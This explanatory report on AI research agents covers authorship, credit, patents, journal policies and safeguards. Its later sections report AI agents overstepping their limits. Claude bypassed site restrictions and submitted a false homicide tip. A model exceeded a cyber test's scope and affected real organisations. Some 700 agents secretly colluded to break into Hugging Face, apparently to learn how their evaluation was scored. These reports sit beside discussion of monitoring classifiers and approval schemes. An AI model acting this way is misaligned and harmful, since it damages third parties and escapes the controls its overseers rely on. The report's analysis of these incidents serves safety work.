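Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that human co-authors often cannot vouch for each other's work. In a large medical trial, the statistician may not understand the biology, the doctors at one site may know little about the others, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole paper. A rule that excludes AI because people cannot vouch for work they did not do and may not understand would exclude many human authors too.

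Levy sees three options for journals. They could stop requiring authors to be accountable, in which case some AI systems would already qualify as authors. They could enforce the requirement strictly and demote many human authors to a lesser category. Or they could require each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI.

The third option works for a team of people because somebody can answer for each part of the study. If an agent did the analysis alone, nobody can answer for that part. The scientist then has to take responsibility for it, which may not be possible.

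ICMJE does not require an author to have done every step of the research. Authors must agree to make sure that questions about any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved. Levy considers this too weak, since a research coordinator with no role in the study could arrange an investigation. But a coordinator would not normally qualify as an author, because ICMJE also requires authors to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or review the paper, and approved the final version.

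The scientist in the coffee study could have found the error without rewriting the program, since looking at the ten shortest nights would probably have revealed the dead batteries. In mathematics, someone who cannot follow a proof can still check that the statement verified in Lean matches the one in the paper. Researchers who have no such check should claim less.

Checking requires the right material and enough time. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did no better than chance when it had only the paper, so a scientist who reads just the draft has probably not checked much either. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a few weeks of agents' output can take one person months to check. If accountability is to mean anything, one person can sign only as many such papers as they have time to check.

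The scientist in the example may not qualify as an author either, since pressing a button and reading the draft is hardly a substantial contribution. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should then do more, ideally from the start, or at least by auditing the data or repeating part of the work before publication. This would also have improved the coffee paper, but it would take back some of the time the agent saved.

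### What each party owes when the result is false

The scientist owes readers a correction or a retraction, along with the data, the code and an honest account of what the agent did. Whether the scientist has also committed misconduct is harder to decide. Under US federal rules, honest error is not misconduct, but an institution can find misconduct if someone acted recklessly, even without intending to deceive. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless. They also say that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication or plagiarism would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on distinguishing negligence from recklessness. The coffee scientist, who read the text but not the code, is a borderline case.

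The employer has to investigate any allegation fairly. It also has duties before anything goes wrong, especially if it encourages staff to use agents. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik recommend training researchers to verify AI output, and suggest that a team could appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the AI-assisted parts. To do much more than take the blame, a guarantor would need access to the logs and time to read them. A guarantor who had both could have caught the battery problem.

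The journal is responsible for promptly warning readers about problems with a paper. COPE's 2025 guidelines advise publishing an expression of concern when a credible problem will take several months to resolve, as Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains. They also advise retraction when there are serious concerns about who is accountable for the research, or when the authors hid an AI's involvement. If an editor only suspects hidden AI use, The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) recommends asking the authors a neutral question instead of accusing them.

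That leaves the developer. Resnik and colleagues compare an agent to a car's fuel pump, which people sensibly repair or replace when it fails rather than blame. But drivers expect the pump's manufacturer to disclose known faults, and a developer could reasonably owe scientists the same, along with complete logs of what the agent did. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like a serial number, so that researchers can find out whether papers made with it share a particular error. The developer could then warn everyone who had used the agent in a similar study.

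Legal liability is narrower. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defect injures them or damages their private property, but a scientist cannot claim for a retracted paper, or a funder for a wasted grant. If a false result harmed patients, a court would still have to trace the injury back through the people who relied on the paper and the scientist who signed it, which would be difficult.

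### Who discovered Anthropic's enzyme system?

An agent might deserve credit for a discovery even if it cannot take the blame for mistakes. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman reject the view that a discoverer must have understanding or self-awareness. On their account, discovery depends on successfully crossing a gap in knowledge, which an AI system could do. Journals could accept this account and still refuse to list the system as an author, because authorship also involves a promise to answer questions later.

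In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses. The dispute over the announcement was partly about this kind of credit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding a "Claude-led discovery". The company said its own part was to write the initial prompt and do the later laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects these reactions.

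Both descriptions can be accurate. People chose the kind of enzyme to look for and built the laboratory that tested the result, while an agent picked out the pattern among thousands of candidates. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes four levels for such cases (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer), each with its own form of credit. Applying the levels consistently may be hard, as it was for the coders in Ding and colleagues' survey. Readers would learn more from a list of who or what did each step.

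Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen expert whose research matched the finding, says he made it first. He had used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account. He told CNN that his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". At first he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies this and that Mestre has stopped using Claude. He has since said that he cannot show that anyone used his work and does not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests.

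Dated drafts could show that Mestre saw the pattern first. To find out whether the agents used his work, someone would need Anthropic's records of its training data and of what the agents read during the search. Outsiders have neither the drafts nor the records, so they cannot yet settle either question.

### Ideas without a source

Agents can also reuse published ideas without credit, and their users may never notice. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI tools may take in material without proper attribution, and makes people responsible for preventing plagiarism. Software can find copied sentences, but it is much worse at recognising an old idea in new words. An agent's literature search can miss such an idea too.

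A scientist who signs such a paper does not intend to steal, but the original researcher still loses the credit. The best precaution is to search again after the result is in, using descriptions of the idea itself rather than the agent's terms for it, and to ask a specialist who would recognise the idea.

### Inventors and patents

A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law. The case, *Thaler v. Vidal*, was about an AI system called DABUS. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued new guidance that treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment. A person must still have conceived the invention, which means having a definite idea of the complete, working thing. A chemist who asks an agent for a drug against a disease and gets back a finished molecule may not meet this test. If no person meets it, the molecule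 can't be validly patented.

The European Patent Office also requires a human inventor. Its Legal Board of Appeal ruled in 2021 that DABUS could not be an inventor because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. But the office does not check whether the person named made the invention. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2024 that applicants can name a person even if an AI system contributed substantially. Applicants in Europe are therefore less likely to have to explain in their applications how much the agent did.

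Resnik and colleagues doubt that the law will soon recognise AI inventors. Corporations have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years and still cannot be inventors, though they can own patents that human inventors transfer to them. *Scientific Muse and Misuse* (2025) cites the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, who in the 1980s listed possible owners of computer-generated work, including the user, the program's developer and the computer itself.

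These rules give companies a reason to describe the same work in two ways. An announcement is more impressive if the model made the discovery with little help, but a patent is safer if a person had the decisive idea.

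## How are publishers, funders and governments adapting?

Journals and conferences have responded to AI-assisted research mainly by limiting how many papers a person can submit and by testing whether authors understand their own papers. Some funders have taken similar steps, and governments are funding computing, data and automated laboratories. Most of the new rules date from 2026, so their effects are still largely unknown.

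### More papers than referees

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for its 2025 conference, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. It also reports that submissions to SODA and ITCS, two theoretical computer science conferences, grew by 50% and 66% in a year.

Journals are running short of reviewers too. Turner's *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) reproduces a letter in which a journal rejected a paper because it had more submissions than its reviewers could handle. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months and was declining more requests than ever. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since ChatGPT launched.

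Some widely shared figures exaggerate the growth in papers. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Peter Woit counted 780 papers on high-energy physics theory for December 2024 and 1,192 for December 2025 on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review. But Chang (2026) noticed in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications* that Woit had searched by the date of each paper's latest version. A paper posted in December 2024 and revised the next spring is missing from the December 2024 count, while the newest papers have had little time for revision, so at least part of the rise comes from the search method.

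These figures don't measure how much of the growth is due to AI. ICLR notes that machine-learning submissions were already rising fast before AI tools could do much of the research. But the number of trained researchers almost certainly didn't triple in a year, so AI probably explains much of ICLR's latest increase.

### What STOC's new rules select for

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and in November its public list showed 1,665. If every paper needs three reports, each of the 99 committee members would be responsible for about 50, compared with about 24 for 800 papers, although outside referees share the work.

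The committee is less worried about wrong papers than about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding it or why it matters. Such authors could not answer questions after a talk, and STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

Each person may appear on at most five submissions. A researcher with a dozen AI-assisted drafts has to choose the best five, but the rule does not limit how many people submit, and newcomers to the field may submit as many papers as experts. Submissions still doubled, though they might have grown more without the limit.

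Submissions also carry the authors' names, which many conferences hide from referees. The committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and names make it easier to find referees who have no conflict of interest. They also let a referee give a famous author the benefit of the doubt. Borowiecki and Law (2026), in *Fairness Trade-offs in Expert Evaluation*, point out that hiding a candidate's identity can reduce bias but may also remove useful information. An author's record helps a referee judge whether the author understands a 100-page proof, but is much less useful for judging the proof itself. An unknown student with a better paper may lose out to a better-known author.

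The organisers post every submission publicly, and STOC's call for papers also required an identical copy on arXiv. Public posting favours authors who finish their papers before the deadline, because everyone can see a rushed draft. It also lets referees give a paper to a language model without breaching confidentiality. But a rival can give the paper to an agent and ask for the next result, a particular risk for small groups that work slowly.

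The most unusual requirement is in STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, which ask for a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Referees don't have to watch the videos, and watching 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would take almost 700 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

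This favours people who are good at explaining mathematics aloud. Most of them probably understand their papers, but a nervous speaker or someone with little spoken English could have a good paper rejected. A fluent speaker could also learn an AI-written script, and referees cannot interrupt a recording to ask questions.

STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. To judge whether the rules worked, the committee would have to record how often a video revealed that authors did not understand their paper, and how often those authors' written submissions had seemed convincing, because acceptance figures alone will not be enough.

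### Limits that fall on newcomers

The large machine-learning conferences have much higher limits. ICLR allows 20 papers per author and CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, allows 25. ICLR's limit affects few people, since fewer than 0.2% of its authors submitted more than 20 papers the year before. Its organisers find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. But they chose a high limit because junior researchers cannot always control which papers their supervisor joins, and could suffer if the supervisor exceeded a lower limit.

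Both conferences have a stricter rule for newcomers. Each person may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review, which usually means that none of the authors has published at a major conference in the field. About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author among the reviewers. ICLR rejected a quarter of these papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers that had one, though some were excellent.

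The newcomer rule would have removed few papers in 2026. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer had authors who submitted more than one such paper. These made up about 1,600 of the 20,000 submissions, or 8%, and the rule would have let each author keep one. ICLR expected such papers to make up a larger share in 2027, but it received 60,000 submissions even with the new limits.

The rule also treats beginners unequally. A first-time author at a university with no established machine-learning researchers can submit one paper, while a beginner in a large laboratory can submit up to 20 if each has a qualified co-author. ICLR admits that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships", putting their names on work they did not contribute to, and asks people to report such offers.

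### Asking authors about their papers

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), invited authors to discuss ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review. *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that one paper's authors withdrew it, another author was too busy to talk, and a third missed the appointment. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, who could not answer basic questions about three of them, such as what a symbol meant. He also found a serious error in one paper's main conclusion, which its author then acknowledged. All ten papers were rejected.

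Shah's interviews show that a short conversation can reveal a lack of understanding that a finished manuscript might hide. Because Shah chose papers that already looked bad, the interviews do not show how common this is among authors.

From January 2027, TMLR will require some authors to complete an automated interview before their papers receive a full review. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) says the interview questions follow principles from educational assessment and have been tested in an experiment with human participants. An author could still use another AI to answer the questions, unless the system can detect this.

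TMLR has also introduced annual submission quotas and now gives every paper one AI review, covering only soundness, in addition to its human reviews. From January, the editors will expect much more ambitious projects than they did a year or two ago, because AI lets people do more with the same effort. This is reasonable for authors who have good agents, but researchers who cannot afford them will have to meet the same standard without that help.

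### Rules for referees, and whether they follow them

Venues have different rules on AI in reviewing. STOC lets referees use it if they disclose how and the authors consent. In its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS forbids referees to write reviews with AI and requires the papers themselves to be written mostly by people. CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, is testing several AI tools in its review process while keeping people responsible for the reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*).

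FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited authors from using AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027, it allows such text if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

Banning reviewers from using AI may have little effect on which papers are accepted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, which had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. One group of reviewers could not use language models, and another could use them for limited help. The policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, but reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy.

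In an anonymous survey of reviewers that 1,486 people answered, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it did not allow. The true figures could be higher, since people who break a rule may be less willing to answer questions about it. Rule-breaking also weakens the experiment as a test of AI itself. If some reviewers under the ban used AI and some under the permissive policy did not, the two groups differed less in their AI use than the rules intended.

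Conferences also offer AI feedback to authors before they submit. In September, ICLR gave its authors a week of free access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, after similar programmes at STOC, ICML and NeurIPS. Only the authors see the feedback. In their announcement, *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) say the aim is to let all authors benefit equally. Among ICML authors who had experimental results and chose to respond, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments. Google staff co-wrote the announcement.

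This is one of the few measures that directly help authors with little money. Google also benefits, because thousands of researchers try its product. Conferences may come to depend on the service, which the company can withdraw or start charging for.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv has no referees, so its rules aim at papers that are obviously careless. Since 2026, authors who post unchecked output from a language model have risked a one-year suspension. CERN Courier (2026) reports that moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

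Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study in which Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can punish offenders on this scale. Even perfect enforcement would mostly remove careless authors, because someone whose agent checks every reference can still post a false result.

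According to The Decoder, arXiv now also requires computer science survey and position papers, which AI can produce especially easily, to pass peer review before they are submitted. Ordinary research papers are exempt. The rule shifts work from arXiv's volunteer moderators to journals and conferences that are already short of referees.

### Counting fewer papers

People submit so much because employers and funders often count papers, and limits on submissions do not change that. A group of theoretical computer scientists has asked hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, with no limit on earlier ones, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands the work. Fortnow (2026) recommends these guidelines in *How Will We Judge?*. One suggested test is a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard and takes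 questions.

If committees follow this advice, a fourth recent paper adds nothing to an application, so candidates have less reason to produce one. The cutoff favours older candidates, though, because they can still show everything they published before July 2026, while a student who starts research now can only ever show three papers.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few attached publications, and that the European Research Council considers up to ten. Every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did, so the practice is far from universal.

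Even when committees judge fewer papers, they still have to decide how much credit the candidate deserves for them. Fortnow asks whether committees will reward good prompts and access to expensive models. Disclosure statements may help less once candidates know that committees judge them by these statements, and some recommendation letters already seem to be AI-generated.

Funders, like publishers, are receiving far more submissions. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six applications per principal investigator per year, after some investigators had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Google DeepMind reports that Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Good writing no longer helps a funder identify good applicants, because an agent can tailor a proposal to the funder's criteria and recent winners. Interviews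 and track records are harder to fake, but interviews cost more, and relying on track records favours established researchers.

### Public money for tools, data and laboratories

Governments have focused on helping scientists use AI. The US Genesis Mission, started by presidential order in November 2025, is meant to connect the experimental facilities of the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. In July 2026, Google DeepMind still described this connection as a future step.

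The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. Britain's Materials Innovation Factory, a single such facility, cost £81 million, about as much as the whole American commitment, so $100 million will not pay for a network of facilities on that scale.

The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. Its central project, a pilot called RAISE, is intended to pool computing power, data and funding for researchers across Europe. The British government published its AI for Science Strategy the following month. Both predate most of the results agents produced in 2026, including the wave of solutions to mathematical problems.

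### Who gains from the main proposals

Google DeepMind has four priorities for governments and funders: give all scientists access to agents, prepare public data for agents to use, expand experimental testing, and let peer reviewers use agents. It recommends letting researchers choose their own tools without lengthy procurement. It expects laboratories to spend more on agents even as the price of a given capability falls, because agents will take on longer tasks.

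The company sells such agents, so the first priority would bring it customers, and the second would make its products more useful at public expense. The proposals still have merit, because scientists outside the companies need access to test the agents independently, and well-documented data help anyone who uses them, including people with free software. For sensitive data, Google DeepMind suggests giving agents the kind of access that researchers have through OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing health records securely.

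Governments would do best to start with the testing of hypotheses. Wider access to AI agents by itself produces more hypotheses, and testing is already the bottleneck in most sciences. Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and funds independent scientists to test hypotheses developed with agents, but that funding comes with access to DeepMind's Co-Scientist. Public laboratories could test ideas from any source, including scientists who used no AI.

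Poorer institutions could gain a lot from cheap agents. Routine theoretical work is already inexpensive, and Gusev and Bernal Neira produced their backlog of drafts on ordinary subscriptions. The most ambitious work can cost far more. OpenAI used about ten thousand agents for 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof, and an outside estimate cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira suggests a customer would pay between several million and about ten million dollars for this. National programmes may narrow the gap in access between universities within a rich country but widen it between countries, unless they also admit researchers from abroad.

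Mandatory logs would cost much less than new laboratories. Journals could require them now, and the auditing experiments described earlier suggest that logs make flaws much easier to find. Readers would benefit most, including scientists at poorer institutions, who could check expensive work without paying to repeat it. Authors would have to store and share large files, and companies might object to revealing how their systems work. Google DeepMind suggests a lighter alternative, a "Human-AI Interaction Card" with the prompts and outputs behind the key insight. The card is quick to read, but an author who chooses its contents can leave out the failed runs.

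Other researchers want to change scientific institutions. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, a June 2026 paper by Wandelt, Spergel and colleagues, argues that systems of many agents could greatly expand science's capacity to form and check hypotheses, but only within institutions redesigned for verification, accountability, interpretability and safety. Redesigning institutions addresses more of the problem than logs or laboratory funding do, because a university that still promotes people for the number of papers they publish will keep producing too many papers. It is also the slowest and hardest proposal to carry out, since universities, journals and funders would have to change together.

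Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that piecemeal rules may not last. Peer review, hiring and funding are based on the assumption that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. Neither holds when agents do the work. Models also improve within months, while institutions take years to change, so a rule designed for today's agents may take effect after developers have replaced them. Gusev and Bernal Neira therefore want institutions to decide now what they will do if, for example, AI review becomes as reliable as expert review.

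AI companies decide when to release results that other people then have to deal with. In September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that the companies were harming the field by using mathematical problems as a benchmark. OpenAI has since announced an independent group of mathematicians, hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on assessing and announcing results. The group can recommend that OpenAI slow down but cannot require it to.

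## How can automated research be kept from causing harm?

Most of the new rules at journals and conferences protect science from bad papers. Research agents can also harm people outside science, in three ways that require different safeguards.

A user might misuse an agent by passing off a poisoning plan as work on pest control and asking for help with the chemistry. An agent might also overstep while doing a harmless task. If a scientist asks for data on coffee and sleep, for example, the agent might register with a medical database under a false name because the site admits only doctors. Research can also lead to a dangerous finding when both the user and the agent behave well. A mathematician might ask a question about prime numbers, and the answer might turn out to be a fast way to read encrypted messages. Research like this, with results that could be used for both good and harm, is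 called dual-use.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects against misuse, but it doesn't help in cases like those of the scientist and the mathematician, who asked for nothing harmful. A safeguard against overstepping can also fail to prevent misuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without acting on goals of its own. According to the paper, this design is meant to prevent people from accidentally losing control of the system, but stopping misuse would take further technical, security and legal measures.

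### Checks between a harmful idea and an experiment

Someone who wants to misuse biology or chemistry needs knowledge, materials and somewhere to work, and each of these is a chance to stop them.

The first check is on the model itself, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. They can also restrict who uses the strongest models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with safeguards to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, before establishing whether the model needed them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now release some models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused other work.

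Refusals work best when a single request reveals the danger. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risks of AI scientists* that a user can divide a harmful project into parts that each look harmless. To catch this, a developer has to look at the whole project, which means keeping records of what its customers do. Strict filters also hinder vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses. Verifying who the user is may help more than making the filter stricter.

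Some genomic and virological datasets already have limits on who may use them. Google DeepMind wants equivalent limits for agents and a record of what the agents did.

The second check is at remote laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots or staff carry them out. The laboratory can verify a customer's identity and employer, ask what the experiment is for, and refuse certain materials. If an agent places the order, the laboratory needs to know which person or institution the agent is acting for.

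Companies that make DNA to order provide the third check. They can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, have a specialist examine any match, and check who the customer is.

| Check | Law or voluntary? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on model access | Largely voluntary, though EU and Californian laws make developers of the most capable models manage or disclose severe risks | People can run open-weight models without the developer's checks |
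| Customer checks at remote laboratories | Voluntary for most work, though laws on listed pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons still apply | Laboratories have no common standard for whom to accept |
| DNA screening | Voluntary for most sellers | Some sellers do not screen |

The EU's AI Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. A specialised research agent may therefore be exempt from rules that apply to the general-purpose model it uses.

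The US came close to making DNA screening compulsory for much of its science. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, already screen orders and customers. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screen. A presidential order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that policy, but the deadline passed without a new policy. At the start of 2026, no US law required every seller to screen. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them.

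Even if four in five sellers screen voluntarily, a determined customer can look for one that doesn't. A law requiring every seller to screen would close this gap within one country. Of the three checks, I think screening has the strongest case for becoming law, because it works whichever model the customer used and adds little work for honest laboratories.

### Agents that overstep

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*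 (2026) reports that the company notified the agencies, briefed the White House and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

An AI agent can cause harm even when its task is harmless. Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), so the police could have spent weeks following a false lead.

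In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported more serious behaviour in tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does by default, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. A research agent with its safeguards on would probably overstep much less often.

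The model may have mistaken the real world for a simulation. Anthropic tested this explanation for other incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. The models in those incidents had kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. Their behavior is somewhat reassuring about their goals, but the test suggests that telling an agent its actions are real will not reliably restrain it.

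In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to work together, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder, but METR concluded that they seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

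Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, contained it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days after Hugging Face went public. An institution that runs agents should be able to recognise their activity before a victim does.

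METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Universities and laboratories that run research agents could do the same. A near miss in one chemistry laboratory would then alert others using the same agent.

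Some safeguards can work without a person watching. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built the classifier for test environments, so a laboratory would need its own version, trained to recognise problems such as an unsafe temperature or an unapproved chemical.

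### Regulating the user, the agent and the surroundings

Tang and colleagues propose a framework for research agents that has three parts:

- Human regulation covers the people involved. Developers would need certification, and users would need a licence, which they would get by completing training and passing a test, much as drivers do. Institutional committees with expertise in AI safety would assess projects in advance.
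- Agent alignment means training agents to recognise risks and to work as careful experts do. One difficulty is that there is plenty of data on what scientists write but little on the sequence of steps they take in a laboratory.
- Environmental feedback means that the agent takes account of the effects of its actions. It might practise in a simulated laboratory first, while software limits which instruments it can use.

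The framework's best idea is to judge an agent by its behaviour as well as its output. An agent can follow every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas, which an experienced chemist might have foreseen. Tang and colleagues note that existing safety benchmarks for scientific agents test whether a model refuses malicious requests. These benchmarks would not have predicted the false police tip, because nobody had made a malicious request.

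But the framework is mostly a list of proposals, and Tang and colleagues give no data on how many accidents it would prevent. Licences would do more to educate honest users than to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model. A simulated laboratory can teach an agent only about the hazards its builders thought to include. Similarly, the robot Adam missed an explanation that its model of yeast could not represent.

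Nor does the framework offer much help with dangerous findings, since its checks mainly govern what agents do, while people decide what to publish.

### The cost of approving every step

Tang and colleagues suggest that a committee of experts could approve each use of a critical tool, but they concede that more thorough checks make an agent slower. If a person has to approve every step, an agent left running overnight will stop at the first one and wait until morning. Adam could set up 1,000 experiments a day, and approving them at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours.

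Someone who approves hundreds of similar steps will also soon stop reading them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Cundy and colleagues, 2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that it remains unclear what would make such approval meaningful.

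*Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* instead asks laboratories to decide which tasks they should not automate at all. It predicts resistance because such limits reduce productivity, but points out that schools still teach children to write by hand although typing is faster. Prohibiting automation makes sense for a few tasks, but for the rest, a laboratory has to decide when a person's approval is worth the delay.

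A simple rule is to ask for approval when:

chance of a harmful mistake × cost of the mistake × share of mistakes the reviewer catches > cost of the review

Suppose a step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, and a reviewer would catch half of the mistakes. If a mistake would ruin a $200 plate of samples, review saves an average of 10 cents, less than the cost of two minutes of a scientist's time. If a mistake would do $1 million of damage, review saves an average of $500. If someone can undo the mistake, it costs only as much as the repair.

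For the worst harms nobody knows the probability, so the calculation is of little use. A laboratory can sort actions into grades instead. For a laboratory looking for enzymes that break down plastic, the grades might be:

| Action | Risk | Reversible? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read papers or analyse data on an isolated computer | Low | Yes | None, but the scaffold keeps a log |
| Run routine tests on harmless enzymes | Low | Yes, apart from the materials used | One approval for the whole batch |
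| Order materials, submit a form or email another laboratory | Moderate | Often not | One person approves each action |
| Work with a hazardous organism or release a dual-use result | High | No | Two qualified people, one from outside the project |

If the agent takes 1,000 steps in a day, 900 might fall in the first row, 80 in the second, 16 in the third and 4 in the fourth. Suppose the batch takes 20 minutes to approve, each outside action takes 5 minutes, and each high-risk step takes two people 15 minutes each. The total is 20 + 80 + 120 = 220 minutes, about a ninth of the time it would take to approve every step. Reviewers would spend 200 of those minutes on the 20 steps that could do real damage.

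The scheme should also give any unfamiliar action the strictest grade until someone has assessed it. Reviewers should grade the whole plan as well as its steps, because individually harmless steps can add up to a harmful project. The outside reviewer matters because the person in charge may be the one who intends misuse.

Tang and colleagues also want to give agents more freedom as they meet safety targets. After 300 supervised actions of one kind without a serious mistake, a laboratory could be 95% confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for routine enzyme tests, but it is far too high for work with a dangerous pathogen, where one mistake could be a disaster. The count should restart when the developer changes the model.

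This scheme would have held back the false police tip, because a person must approve any form submitted to an outside organisation. If it had relied on the agents to ask for approval, it would have done little to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, because those agents were already using a channel that nobody had authorised. Software outside the agents' control therefore has to assign the grades and block any action that lacks approval.

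### Findings that are dangerous to publish

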